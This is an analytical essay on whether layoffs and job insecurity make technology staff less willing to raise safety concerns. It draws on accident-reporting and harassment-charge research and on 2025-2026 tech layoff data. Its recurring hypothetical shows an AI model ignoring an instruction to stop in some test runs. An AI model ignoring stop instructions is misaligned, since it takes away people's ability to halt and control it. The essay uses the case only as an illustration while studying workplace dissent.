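# Do layoffs and job insecurity weaken internal safety dissent at technology firms?

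## Safety dissent, job insecurity and the ways one could affect the other

Internal safety dissent means staff telling colleagues, managers or the board that a product, decision or practice is unsafe, for example by objecting to a release. Technology companies have cut hundreds of thousands of jobs since 2022, and some of them build AI systems whose faults their own staff are often the first to see. If the prospect of losing their jobs makes those staff less willing to object, the cuts reduce safety.

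Suppose an engineer is testing an AI model that her company plans to release in nine days. In three of forty test runs, the model ignored an instruction to stop. She can't reproduce the fault on demand, and a colleague thinks the testing software is to blame. Last week the company announced that it would cut a tenth of its jobs, and it will tell staff who is leaving shortly after the release. She could write to the release manager tonight, mention the problem over lunch, run more tests and hope there is time, or let it go. Without proof, she risks being wrong in front of the people who are deciding whom to lay off.

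### The terms

Workplace researchers would call her email to the release manager "voice", which means raising a concern, idea or objection at work with someone who could act on it. Voice also includes suggestions for a better holiday rota, so accident researchers use the narrower term "safety voice". In *Speaking up to prevent harm*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie define safety voice as speaking up to prevent physical harm from hazardous situations. They also quote an older definition that includes concerns raised through formal or informal channels with a manager, coworker, union official or government official.

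Internal safety dissent is narrower than this because it stays within the firm, but wider because it also covers non-physical harm, such as an AI model leaking medical records or helping someone write malicious software. *Walking the Plank* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019) also mentions psychological, social and ethical harm, but suggests that physical harm is the easiest to study because it is closer to the hazard and less ambiguous. This calls for caution in applying findings from hospitals, cockpits and building sites to AI developers, since a nurse who sees the wrong drug in a syringe knows more about the danger than the engineer does from her three odd runs.

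Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the firm. Internal whistleblowing overlaps with dissent. For example, a report to the company's audit committee is both, while a report to a regulator is only external whistleblowing. Exit means leaving the firm, either instead of objecting internally or after doing so.

The main distinction on the employer's side is between layoffs and targeted dismissals. In a layoff, the employer dismisses people to cut or reorganise jobs, not for anything they did. In a targeted dismissal, the employer fires a particular person for a stated fault, which that person may dispute. In practice, the two are often hard to tell apart. A manager who must cut three people from a team of twelve still has to choose which three, and if a known critic is among them, the other nine can't tell whether the criticism influenced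 the choice. An employer can use a layoff to retaliate against someone for raising a concern, and staff can also suspect retaliation where there was none.

US law does little to remove this doubt. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) traces the default rule, at-will employment, to the late nineteenth century. Under this rule, an employer may dismiss a worker without just cause, for any reason the law does not forbid, though courts and legislatures have since added exceptions, including some for whistleblowers.

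Job insecurity is a worker's own sense that she may lose her job, whether or not she will. In *Voice and silence as immediate consequences of job insecurity*, Breevaart, Lopez Bohle and colleagues treat this fear as separate from actual job loss. They expect it to change from week to week, as rumours of a merger raise it or reassurance from management lowers it. Two people on the same team can also feel differently about the same announcement. So layoffs don't necessarily make everyone insecure, and workers can feel insecure even when no jobs are cut. Even a solid finding that insecure workers speak up less would not show how much insecurity a given round of layoffs produces, or in whom.

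### Why silence is hard to measure

If the engineer tells no one, the release manager sees a form with no objections, just as he would if the model had no fault or if it had one that nobody had noticed.

Silence here means knowingly withholding a concern. Noort and colleagues distinguish being concerned from speaking up, which people tend to confuse. The engineer who lets the problem go is concerned and silent. Her colleague, who blames the testing software, is also silent, but he has no concern to withhold. A reviewer who asks about the stop instruction because she asks every time is speaking up without being worried. The engineer might also say nothing but add a filter that catches the fault, which reduces the hazard without any manager hearing of it.

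Some simple arithmetic helps here. The number of concerns that reach managers equals the number of staff, times the share of staff who have a concern, times the share of those who raise it. Take an invented company with 1,000 engineers, of whom 4% come across something worrying in a given quarter. If half of them speak up, managers hear 20 concerns. The company then announces cuts, and the next quarter managers hear 16. Here are three ways that could happen:

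- Fear has lowered the share who speak from 50% to 40%.
- The company has laid off 200 engineers, and the other 800 notice and report things exactly as before.
- The share with a concern has fallen from 4% to 3.2%. The products may have become safer, or the people who knew where to look may have left, or those who remain may be too busy to look.

Silence explains a drop in the number of safety concerns raised after layoffs only if a smaller share of the staff who notice problems report them. A steady number isn't reassuring either, because layoffs could lead to more faults, through fewer testers and tighter deadlines, while making staff less likely to report them, and the two effects could cancel out.

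Surveys are an imperfect way to measure silence about safety. Noort and colleagues note that answering a survey about silence means speaking up about not having spoken up. People also forget, or prefer to remember themselves as braver than they were. Anonymity may not fix these problems. In their review of the field, Noort and colleagues suggest that anonymous answers could overstate how often people speak up, because the wish to appear to do the right thing may outweigh any risk in answering.

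Job insecurity probably makes these errors worse. A worker who is too frightened to tell her boss about a fault may be too frightened to admit her silence on a questionnaire sent through her employer, in which case the survey misses silence where it is most common. Surveys can also overstate the effect of insecurity on silence. Someone having a miserable month may give gloomy answers about both her job prospects and her own candour, and the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. Surveys usually miss people who have already lost their jobs, too.

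Other observers also struggle to tell whether employees are withholding safety concerns. Breevaart and colleagues point out that supervisors and coworkers can't easily distinguish someone who is holding back from someone who has nothing to say. Outsiders see resignations, leaks and open letters, which mostly come from disputes the firm failed to settle internally. If an engineer's email delays a release by a week while someone fixes a fault, the public never learns about the dissent. A firm with a clean public record may therefore be suppressing objections or handling them well.

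### Leaving and complaining

Much of the research on voice goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they deal with gets worse. In *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication. An engineer can do both, for example by resigning and sending a blunt memo on her last day. It's less clear where doing neither fits. Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon (2018), in *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence*, suggest that silence can turn into exit, when people without a voice leave, or into loyalty, when they stay and put up with things in the hope of improvement.

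Hirschman's idea is relevant to layoffs because the ease of leaving can either strengthen complaint or replace it. If good jobs elsewhere are plentiful, an engineer can press her objection harder, because a manager who dismisses it may lose her. This only works if the company would rather accept a delay than replace her, and if it believes she would go. But plentiful jobs also let her leave without arguing. Hirschman described the relation as hydraulic, meaning that discontent which escapes through exit no longer builds up pressure behind voice.

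When layoffs spread across the industry and good jobs become scarce, nobody believes a threat to quit, so there should be less dissent if it depends mainly on leverage. But people who can't leave also have a stronger reason to fix the place where they work, so there could be more dissent if it depends mainly on pressure. Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is bigger.

Hirschman (1980), in an essay that shares the title *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* with his earlier book, gives a reason to care whether people leave (exit) or speak up (voice). In some fields, demand for a service arrives before anyone really knows how to provide it. His main example is day care for small children. Producers in these fields need detailed information about what is going wrong, which voice supplies and the "bareness and blankness of silent exit" does not. AI safety looks like such a field, and an engineer who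 resigns without explanation gives the firm none of that information.

The same essay offers the best case for expecting dissent to survive hard times. Voice normally takes time and carries risk, while everybody shares the benefit. Hirschman observes that people who seem apathetic often care considerably but expect someone else to make the effort. (Two engineers could each know about the stop instruction and each assume that the other has reported it.) But the American protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings, convinced him that the effort can itself become a benefit, because people who feel strongly enough about a public matter want to take part. He expected this particularly where safety is at stake, so that buyers who find a car dangerous complain, while those who find it ugly go to another maker.

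I would be cautious about applying Hirschman's scheme directly to employees, because his examples are customers, shareholders and citizens. Employees who complain risk being fired before they choose to leave, a risk that a carmaker's customers don't face and that his scheme mostly leaves out.

### Four routes from job cuts to dissent

Job cuts could change the amount of safety dissent inside a firm in at least four ways.

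- People who expect another round may keep quiet so that no manager has a reason to pick them. Silence of this kind, among people whom nobody has punished but who saw or feared that others were, is a chilling effect.
- Cuts across an industry worsen the outside option, which is whatever a worker would have if the job ended: another job, savings or unemployment benefit. Losing the job then costs more, even if the chance of losing it hasn't changed.
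- The cuts may remove the testers, reviewers or whole teams who used to raise concerns. The firm then goes quieter even if nobody who remains is any more afraid.
- Cuts may make people angry enough to object to things they would otherwise have let pass.

In the arithmetic above, fear and worse job prospects elsewhere lower the share of concerned staff who speak up, and anger raises it. Removing staff affects the other two numbers, the size of the staff and the share who notice anything.

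An employee's expected loss from speaking up is roughly the chance that it leads to dismissal times the loss if it does. For example, a well-known researcher with a 20% risk of being pushed out for objecting, who would be out of work for only a month, would face an expected loss of about a fifth of a month's pay. So would a support engineer with a 2% risk who would need ten months to find another job. This estimate leaves out unvested equity, the promised company shares that employees forfeit by leaving too soon, which can make dismissal expensive even for someone with another offer.

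Johnson and colleagues reason that complaints make hazards expensive for an employer, through fines and bad publicity, so an employer whose workers are afraid to complain has less reason to remove the hazards. They study workplace injuries, and their argument applies to AI developers only to the extent that a complaint can harm the company.

People who disagree about how layoffs affect dissent largely disagree about which route matters most. One view is that fear of losing a job keeps staff silent, mainly through the first two routes. A second view is that this fear has little effect on AI safety staff, who are in such demand that their outside options stay good even while other people's get worse. A third view is that layoffs matter less than the firing of critics and the disbanding of safety teams, which fall under the removal route and are mostly targeted decisions. Anger could offset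 the effects described in any of these views.

These views can each be partly right. A researcher with other job offers and a support engineer with none may work on the same release, and fear may silence only the engineer. The routes also reinforce each other. When a company fires an outspoken critic, it loses that person's objections, and everyone who hears about the firing has to decide whether to raise their own.

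## The view that fear of losing a job keeps staff silent

Several labour economists have argued that workers withhold bad news when they become more likely to lose their jobs, or when losing them would cost more. In this view, a worker weighs the chance that speaking up will get a hazard fixed against the chance that it will make her an obvious choice when the firm has to cut someone. She may therefore stay silent even if she isn't unusually timid and her boss hasn't threatened her. Economists have tested the idea mainly on factory injuries and sexual harassment, because both leave official records, unlike most objections inside AI developers.

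### The worker's calculation

*Recessions are bad for workplace safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of a hospital nurse who strains her back when a patient loses his balance. She can report the accident or keep quiet. If she reports it, the hospital changes her work, for instance by having a colleague help with lifting, which makes another injury less likely. But demand may fall, and the hospital would then have to dismiss one of its two workers.

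The model's key assumption is that if only one of the two workers has reported an accident, the employer dismisses that one. The employer can't see how accident-prone each worker is, so it treats a report as a sign of more accidents to come. Dismissing the reporter also saves the cost of the fix. If both workers have reported, or neither has, the employer picks at random. If her colleague has stayed quiet, a worker who reports therefore raises her chance of dismissal in a downturn from 50% to 100%.

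Her decision depends on five quantities:

- δ is the chance that the employer has to dismiss one of the two workers.
- q is the chance that the accident happens to her again if nobody fixes the cause.
- qγ (a single symbol) is the same chance after a fix.
- w − b is what she loses if she loses the job. Here w is her wage and b is the value of her outside option.
- α is how much the accident hurts her.

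She reports if

½δq + (1 − δ)(q − qγ) > ½δ(w − b)/α

The right-hand side is the worker's expected loss from reporting, relative to the harm from the accident. The expected loss is the extra chance of dismissal, ½δ, times what she would lose if dismissed. The first term on the left is the benefit of avoiding a repeat injury if she reports and loses her job in a downturn, since she might have been injured again had she kept quiet and stayed. The second term is the benefit of the fix if there are no job cuts.

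Suppose q is 0.5, qγ is 0.1, w − b is 1.5 and α is 1. The left-hand side is then 0.4 − 0.15δ and the right-hand side is 0.75δ, so the two are equal when the layoff risk δ is about 0.44. Above that level, she keeps quiet. The table shows this case and three variations, all with invented numbers.

| Case | q | qγ | w − b | α | She reports if δ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.44 |
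| The accident hurts twice as much | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.76 |
| She has a good outside option | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 (any layoff risk) |
| The accident is less likely to recur | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.20 |

Boone and colleagues prove the general version of the first two rows. Reports become rarer as δ rises and more common as α rises, and δ has less effect when the harm is greater.

A worker is also more willing to report if her colleague already has. In the starting case, her threshold rises from 0.44 to about 0.57. Reporting still adds ½δ to her chance of dismissal, but she now has an even chance of surviving a cut and benefiting from the fix.

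In the model, a missing report isn't always a loss. When δ is close to zero, workers report everything, including accidents they privately know are unlikely to recur, and the firm spends money on fixes that aren't worth their cost. Under some further conditions, the firm spends too little on safety once layoff risk passes a certain level, because workers report too little.

Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, point out that workers only need to believe that their employer would single out those who file reports, whether or not it does. They add that a firm could gain from a reputation for dismissing these workers, even if it knew that a report revealed nothing about the worker, because the reputation would discourage costly reports.

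### Accident reports when jobs are scarce

If fear discourages reporting, reported accidents should fall when unemployment is high, but accidents that nobody can hide should not. Boone and van Ours tested this on 16 rich countries, using 314 yearly observations between 1975 and 2001. They compared each country's accident rate with its unemployment rate, after allowing for fixed differences between countries, shocks common to all countries in a given year, and each country's long-run trend.

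When the unemployment rate rose by a tenth, say from 5% to 5.5%, reported non-fatal accidents fell by about 3%. At that rate, doubling unemployment from 4% to 8% would cut these reports by about a fifth. Fatal accidents fell by only 0.3% for the same rise in unemployment, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Although deaths at work are rare, the fatal estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall as large as the non-fatal one.

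Boone and van Ours tested whether work gets safer in a slump because people work fewer hours and firms hire fewer novices. They added working hours and employment growth to their analysis, but neither had a detectable effect on accidents, and the link with unemployment barely changed. They also split the countries by how generous their unemployment benefits were. A 10% rise in unemployment went with 3.1% fewer reported accidents where benefits were low, and 1.5% fewer where they were high. This fits the view that fear of dismissal discourages reporting, because generous benefits make dismissal less frightening but shouldn't make factories safer.

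This is good evidence for the theory, but it leaves some doubt. Deaths and minor injuries can have different causes. If people lift and carry more slowly when orders are down, strained backs might become rarer while fatal falls don't, even if workers report every injury. Countries with generous benefits also differ from others in many ways, including how hard it is to dismiss people. And high unemployment usually comes with more layoffs, so we can't tell from national figures whether workers are reacting to a higher chance of losing their jobs or to worse prospects afterwards.

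### Cuts at the worker's own firm

The 2011 study is the closest of these to the question about layoffs, because Boone and colleagues measured job cuts at each firm. They linked Austria's accident insurance records to social security records for 205,170 male blue-collar workers aged 25 to 49 at 1,256 manufacturing firms between 2000 and 2006. They counted 3,908 severe accidents, which led to a hospital stay, a disability pension or death, and 60,172 moderate ones, which led to none of these.

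They first checked whether employers get rid of people who report accidents. In any given month, a worker who had reported one in the previous year was 0.15 percentage points more likely to lose his job, against an average risk of 0.75%. Over a year, that adds about 1.8 points to a risk of roughly 9%. The estimate allows for lasting differences between firms and between workers, such as how careless they are. Moderate accidents account for nearly all of the effect. The researchers suggest that severe ones don't add to the risk because Austrian law makes it hard to dismiss someone who has permanently lost at least half of his capacity to work.

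So the key assumption holds only in a much weaker form, because people who report are about a fifth more likely to leave, not certain to leave. If reporting raises the worker's chance of being the one dismissed from 50% to 60%, rather than to 100%, then with the numbers from the starting case she would report at any level of layoff risk. She would stay silent only if the penalty for reporting during actual job cuts were much larger than this average, if she believed it was, or if she had more to lose or less to gain than in the example.

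It's also unclear whether the Austrian firms were reacting to the accident reports or only to the absences that followed. A moderate accident led to 12.5 days of absence on average, and workers with more sick leave were more likely to lose their jobs. The researchers also counted workers as fired if they went from a job to unemployment or out of the labour force, which would include some who resigned.

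Boone and colleagues then looked at whether workers report less when they can expect cuts. They used the share of staff that the firm had just dismissed as a proxy for the cuts its workers expected. That share averaged 1.3% a month, and when it rose by one standard deviation (1.9 points), workers became 2.1% less likely to report a moderate accident.

That is a small effect, but technology companies often make much larger cuts. If the relationship stayed linear, dismissing a tenth of the workforce in one month would reduce moderate reports by about 11%. That estimate extrapolates far beyond most of the variation Boone and colleagues observed, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

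They found no statistically significant effect on severe accidents, and they treat this as strong support for the theory. The support is weaker than that, because severe accidents are so rare that a change of this size would be very hard to detect. In relative terms, the estimate for severe accidents is also a fall of about 2%, much like the one for moderate accidents, but its margin of error runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 3%. The Austrian data therefore can't show whether reporting of severe accidents falls less than reporting of moderate ones. The comparison of fatal and non-fatal accidents across countries is much better evidence on that point.

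Boone and colleagues also acknowledge that their data show fewer reports in bad times than in good times, but not which number is accurate. Workers may under-report when they fear cuts, or over-report when they don't.

### Making job loss less costly

If people keep quiet because they can't afford to lose their jobs, more generous unemployment benefits should lead more of them to speak up. Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, tested this with a natural experiment, which estimates cause and effect from an outside change that affects some people and not others. They used a series of large increases in unemployment benefits.

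After benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The extra violations are some evidence that the added complaints weren't trivial, although more complaints also bring more inspections, which will usually turn up something. The effect was concentrated in firms with poor employee relations, weak internal controls and little monitoring, where Heese and Perez-Cavazos expected retaliation to be more likely. We would expect this pattern if benefits made employees less afraid of losing their jobs, and would have less reason to expect it if benefits encouraged complaints for some unrelated reason.

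Employees' silence matters because regulators depend on their complaints. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025) notes that employees prompt more than half of inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator.

In *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, Grittner and Johnson (2021) found that Secure Communities, a US immigration enforcement programme, made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about poor working conditions, and that injury rates then rose. Because the threat was immigration enforcement, the study can't show how far a layoff would silence anyone. But it supports a claim that the other studies mostly assume, that people get hurt when workers stop complaining.

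### Harassment charges

The studies of accidents could use deaths as a check because they are hard to hide, but harassment has no equivalent. In *Why is Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (*American Economic Review*, March 2026), Dahl and Knepper instead looked at the quality of the complaints that people did file.

In the United States, a worker can file a harassment charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against discrimination at work. Dahl and Knepper count a charge as having merit if the employer settles, the worker withdraws it after receiving some benefit, or the agency finds reasonable cause to believe it. Fear of dismissal is reasonable here, since about 70% of the harassment charges that alleged retaliation involved a firing.

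Their reasoning builds on the accident model. A victim files a charge only if the harassment is bad enough to justify the risk. When losing the job would do her more harm, that threshold rises, and the milder or less clear-cut cases are no longer filed. The remaining charges are stronger on average, so the share with merit goes up. If the agency's standards haven't changed, and employers' behaviour hasn't changed for some unrelated reason, a higher share with merit means that more victims are staying silent.

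The first test used unemployment and about 195,000 charges filed between 1995 and 2016. When a county's unemployment rose by the equivalent of one percentage point, the share of charges with merit rose by about 0.3% of its usual level of 25.5%, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. Comparing industries within states gave an increase of about 0.5%, and using the county's unemployment rate instead of the number of unemployed people gave 1.6%. When the comparison of industries also allowed for the number of layoffs and other dismissals, the estimate fell to about 0.2% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This test is therefore fairly weak evidence, especially about the effect of poor job prospects separately from layoffs.

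The second test was much stronger. In July 2013, North Carolina cut its maximum weekly unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20, and it tightened eligibility rules. The cuts also made residents ineligible for a further 47 weeks of federal benefits. The state made them because its unemployment fund was close to insolvency, not because its labour market was getting worse, so they are a useful natural experiment. Dahl and Knepper compared North Carolina with other Southern states that had left their benefits alone. The share of harassment charges with merit in North Carolina rose by 6.7 percentage points relative to those states, from a base of 21.1%, an increase of about a third.

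In a recession, employers may have less money to fight charges, which would raise the share found to have merit even if victims were just as willing to file. This could distort the first test but not this one, because a cut in state benefits doesn't affect the employer's legal budget.

But the number of charges in North Carolina didn't clearly fall, as we would expect if victims were staying silent. Suppose victims had filed 100 charges before the cut, 21 of them with merit. For silence alone to raise that share to 28%, about 24 of the 79 charges without merit would have to disappear, a fall of about 24% in the total. The estimated fall was about 2%, and the margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 16%. So unless the share with merit really rose by much less than the central estimate, the whole explanation can't be that harassment stayed the same and victims reported less of it.

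Dahl and Knepper answer that employers respond too, much as Johnson and colleagues argue for workplace hazards. When victims are slower to complain, harassment gets worse and some of the new cases reach the agency, so the number of charges could go up or down. They say they can't tell how much of the rise in the merit of charges comes from victims' higher thresholds for complaining and how much from worse behaviour by firms.

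Dahl and Knepper's earlier draft, *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (2022), offers some evidence that harassment itself increases when unemployment rises. Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" rose and fell with national unemployment and spiked in the recession that began in 2007, while the number of formal charges hardly moved. This is suggestive at best, because it's a single national series dominated by one recession and people can search for the phrase without having been victims.

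If this answer is right, fear at an AI developer could lead to more faults as well as fewer warnings about them, though none of these studies tested that.

### From factories to AI developers

These studies cover manual workers who had been hurt, employees who complained to a regulator about their own workplace, and victims of harassment. In nearly every case, a fix would have protected the person deciding whether to speak, whereas the engineer with three odd test runs is deciding whether to protect strangers.

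The model can be adapted to her case with two changes. First, α has to stand for how much she minds harm to other people, which may be much less than how much she would mind being hurt herself. Second, the nurse benefits from the fix only if she keeps her job, while a patch to an AI model protects its users whether or not the engineer still works there. If the firm would make the fix even after dismissing her, and she would care about the outcome just as much from outside, she should report when

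δ < 2α(q − qγ)/(w − b)

With the numbers from the starting case, this raises her threshold from 0.44 to about 0.53. If she minds the harm only a fifth as much, the threshold drops to about 0.11, and she stays quiet even when layoffs are fairly unlikely. If she minds it twice as much, she reports at any level of layoff risk. Because AI safety concerns mainly protect others, fear could matter either more or less, depending on how strongly people feel about the harm. Hirschman observed that people will take trouble over public matters they care about, especially safety, which suggests that some AI staff have a high α. People who chose to work on safety probably have a higher α than most of their colleagues.

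Employers also have a less clear motive for singling out an engineer who reports a problem than a factory worker who reports an accident. The employer in the model dismisses the factory worker first because her report suggests that she will cost the firm money in future. An engineer's report is about the product and may even show that she is good at her job. She still causes delay and may annoy the people deciding whom to keep, and the firm might want to discourage others from making similar reports.

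However, in the model, the employer can verify an accident once the worker reports it. The engineer can't reproduce the fault she found, so she might suffer the full consequences of speaking up without getting it fixed. That makes silence more likely than in the model.

Another difference is who receives the warning. Heese and Perez-Cavazos studied complaints to a regulator, and Dahl and Knepper studied charges filed with a federal agency, both of which are external whistleblowing. When losing a job becomes less costly, a worker who used to argue with her manager may go to the regulator instead, so complaints can rise even if nobody who was silent has started to speak up. That leaves the two studies of accident reports as the closest evidence on what employers hear, but reporting a back injury is rather different from telling an employer not to launch a product. Surveys of insecure employees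 measure speaking up to managers more directly, though they are worse at separating cause from correlation.

*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, examined the careers, finances and social lives of up to 1,168 people who had sued firms for defrauding the US government. These whistleblowers are closer to AI staff in one respect, because they were mainly protecting taxpayers, and AI staff would mainly be protecting the public. But all of them had spoken up, so the study can't show how many others kept quiet for fear of the same treatment.

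A change in unemployment benefits would also probably have little effect on a highly paid engineer. North Carolina's cuts halved the maximum an unemployed worker could collect from the state, from about $14,000 to about $7,000. For an engineer earning $180,000 a year, the lost $7,000 is about two weeks' pay. Her loss from dismissal depends much more on her job prospects, savings and unvested equity. The model's logic still applies, since w − b covers all of these, but the estimates based on benefits don't measure how large the effect would be for her.

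Dahl and Knepper compared industries that pay above the median with those that pay below it. The effect of unemployment on the quality of harassment charges was about 0.55% per percentage point in the better-paid industries and 0.40% in the others. There's no sign that better-paid workers are unaffected, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero, and most workers in the better-paid industries earn far less than an AI researcher.

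### Which warnings would go missing first

If fear does silence some AI staff, it would probably suppress some warnings more than others. In the model, a worker first keeps quiet about harms that are minor or unlikely to recur. In the table above, cutting the chance of recurrence from 0.5 to 0.2 lowered her threshold from 0.44 to 0.20. Dahl and Knepper's results fit this pattern, since the weaker charges seemed to drop out.

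For an engineer, q would be roughly her estimate of the chance that the fault is real and will show up again after release. If she has seen the model ignore an instruction to stop in every test, that chance is close to 1. If she has seen it three times in forty runs and a colleague blames the software, it may be 0.2 or lower. This suggests that moderate and ambiguous warnings would disappear first, at levels of layoff risk where staff would still raise most clear and serious ones. Nobody has tested this at an AI developer.

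The evidence from factories doesn't show that people would still report the most dangerous problems. Fatal accidents get into the statistics because nobody can hide a death, not because a worker decided that the harm was serious enough to risk reporting. The worst accidents in a factory are usually also the most visible, but in AI development, a fault that could do enormous damage may first appear as a few strange results that are easy to explain away. An engineer may care a great deal about the harm and still think that the results probably don't point to a real problem.

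Some of the missing warnings would be false alarms, and a team nine days from a release might be glad to get fewer of those. In the model, too, workers with nothing to fear report more than they should. But the engineer's employer can't tell which of the warnings it never received were false alarms. A company that checked only whether staff still reported obvious failures would see no change.

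## The view that AI safety staff are too sought after to be silenced

The reporting model predicts silence only when losing the job would leave the worker worse off. If a rival would hire a researcher the week after her company fired her, she has little to lose by reporting a fault, however many colleagues the company is laying off. On this view, findings about Austrian factory workers are a poor guide to AI developers, because the people best placed to recognise a dangerous model, and whose objections managers take most seriously, would also find new work fastest.

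Managers also have a reason to tolerate a researcher's objections, because she may take her knowledge of the company's methods to a competitor if they fire her.

Competition for the best-known researchers is fierce. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, along with key members of his start-up's team and its technology, but he left for OpenAI in June 2026 (Haranas, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*, 2026). OpenAI's other recruits in 2026 include a researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs (Haranas, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*). The number of jobs has also grown quickly. Anthropic had about 300 staff in 2023 (Pasricha, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*) and 5,300 when it listed its shares in November 2026.

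But Shazeer builds models, and the market for people who find faults in them may be much smaller. The best example of a sought-after safety researcher is Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI. He resigned in May 2024, publicly criticised the company's priorities, and joined Anthropic within two weeks. He was already famous in the field, though, so his case doesn't show what would happen to a junior member of his team.

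### Who is losing jobs

Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have been adding researchers. Meta is the clearest exception. In October 2025, it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, or roughly one in six, leaving just under 3,000. It cut jobs in FAIR, its long-standing research group, and in product and infrastructure teams, but spared TBD Lab, the new group for which it had spent the summer recruiting top researchers from its rivals. This fits the view fairly well, because Meta protected the people who would have been hardest to replace, but researchers in FAIR have less reason to feel secure.

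Companies can still fire people who are sought after. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 over what it called a breach of trust, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Those were targeted dismissals, and the researchers dispute the reason.

Engineers and product staff at large technology firms are in a much worse position. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that technology employers announced 178,450 cuts between January and November 2026, 16% more than in the same months of 2025, while the total for all employers fell by 41%. The pace had slowed by November, when technology employers announced 6,949 cuts, 44% fewer than a year earlier.

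Other counts differ, partly because they cover different countries and companies. The tracker Layoffs.fyi had counted 123,305 technology layoffs worldwide by early September 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026).

The table shows four large cuts and draws on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, Zillman's *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'* (2026), and TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026).

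| Company | Jobs cut | Rough share of staff | Stated link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14,000 in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026 | 10% of corporate staff | The chief executive first predicted savings from AI, then blamed "culture" and too many layers |
| Meta | 8,000 in 2026 | 10% | To offset spending on AI |
| Block | 4,000 in early 2026 | 40% | Higher productivity with AI |
| Atlassian | 1,600 in early 2026 | 10% | Higher productivity with AI |

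Oracle has also cut an estimated 30,000 jobs in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The morale of tech workers is plunging as layoffs mount* (2026). The article also reports figures from Blind, where verified employees post anonymously. Before the big layoffs began in late 2022, Meta and Microsoft staff posted about career success more than four times as often as about job insecurity. Since then, they have posted about insecurity 1.5 times as often as about success. People worried about layoffs may be more likely to use Blind, so these figures probably overstate the change, though it is large.

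These workers' job prospects elsewhere have also worsened. Between 2023 and 2025, postings for jobs such as software developer fell more than twice as fast as those for other office jobs, according to the Daily Herald's *Big Tech takes a harder line against worker activism, political dissent*. The engineer with three odd test runs probably has more in common with these workers than with Shazeer.

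No company seems to be paying billions to hire trust-and-safety or policy staff, who write and enforce the rules on what a product may do. Challenger groups job cuts by industry, so its totals don't separate these staff from programmers, and the evidence about them comes from individual companies. In the same week as the cuts to its AI division, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from the group that reviews its products for privacy and other risks, the *New York Times* reported. Meta had automated much of that work. In August 2025, TikTok announced that it would cut hundreds of trust-and-safety jobs in Britain, moving some of the work to other offices and relying more on AI.

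Contract workers who rate AI output have the weakest position. Developers pay them, usually through another company, to judge whether a chatbot's answers are accurate and safe. In September 2025, *Wired* reported that the contractor GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, including its Gemini chatbot, in at least two rounds. The layoffs came during a dispute over pay and working conditions. At least two of the workers complained of unfair dismissal to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects collective action at work. Google said they were GlobalLogic's employees, not its own. The same month, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, laid off about 500 people who labelled data for its chatbot, about a third of that team.

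The GlobalLogic dispute was mainly about pay, and the timing doesn't prove retaliation. But raters also have safety concerns. In December 2024, *TechCrunch* reported that GlobalLogic had told them to stop skipping questions outside their expertise, which worried some raters who had to judge medical answers. A rater with a concern like this must persuade the contractor, which must then persuade its client. She also has no shares or rival offers to fall back on.

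Whether layoffs barely affect the people whose dissent matters most depends on who those people are. Even if only a researcher can explain why a model ignores instructions, a rater may be the first person to read a dangerous answer. If researchers learn about faults from raters and engineers, fear among those staff also limits what researchers know, including researchers who are not afraid themselves.

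### Cuts that companies blame on AI

Zillman reports that US employers gave AI as a reason for 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, or 4.5%. Between January and November 2026, they cited it for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, according to Challenger figures in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). AI's share rose partly because other cuts fell. If employers had announced as many cuts in total as in the first eleven months of 2025, the share would have been about 12%.

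These figures cover all industries. Even if technology firms had made every cut attributed to AI in 2026, a fifth of their cuts would have had another stated cause. In November, many of the employers citing AI were insurers and makers of consumer goods, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

An employer who cites AI for layoffs may mean that AI already does the work, that it soon will, or, as at Meta, that the company needs the money for data centres. Some employers may be using AI as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway, which the research firm Forrester calls "AI-washing".

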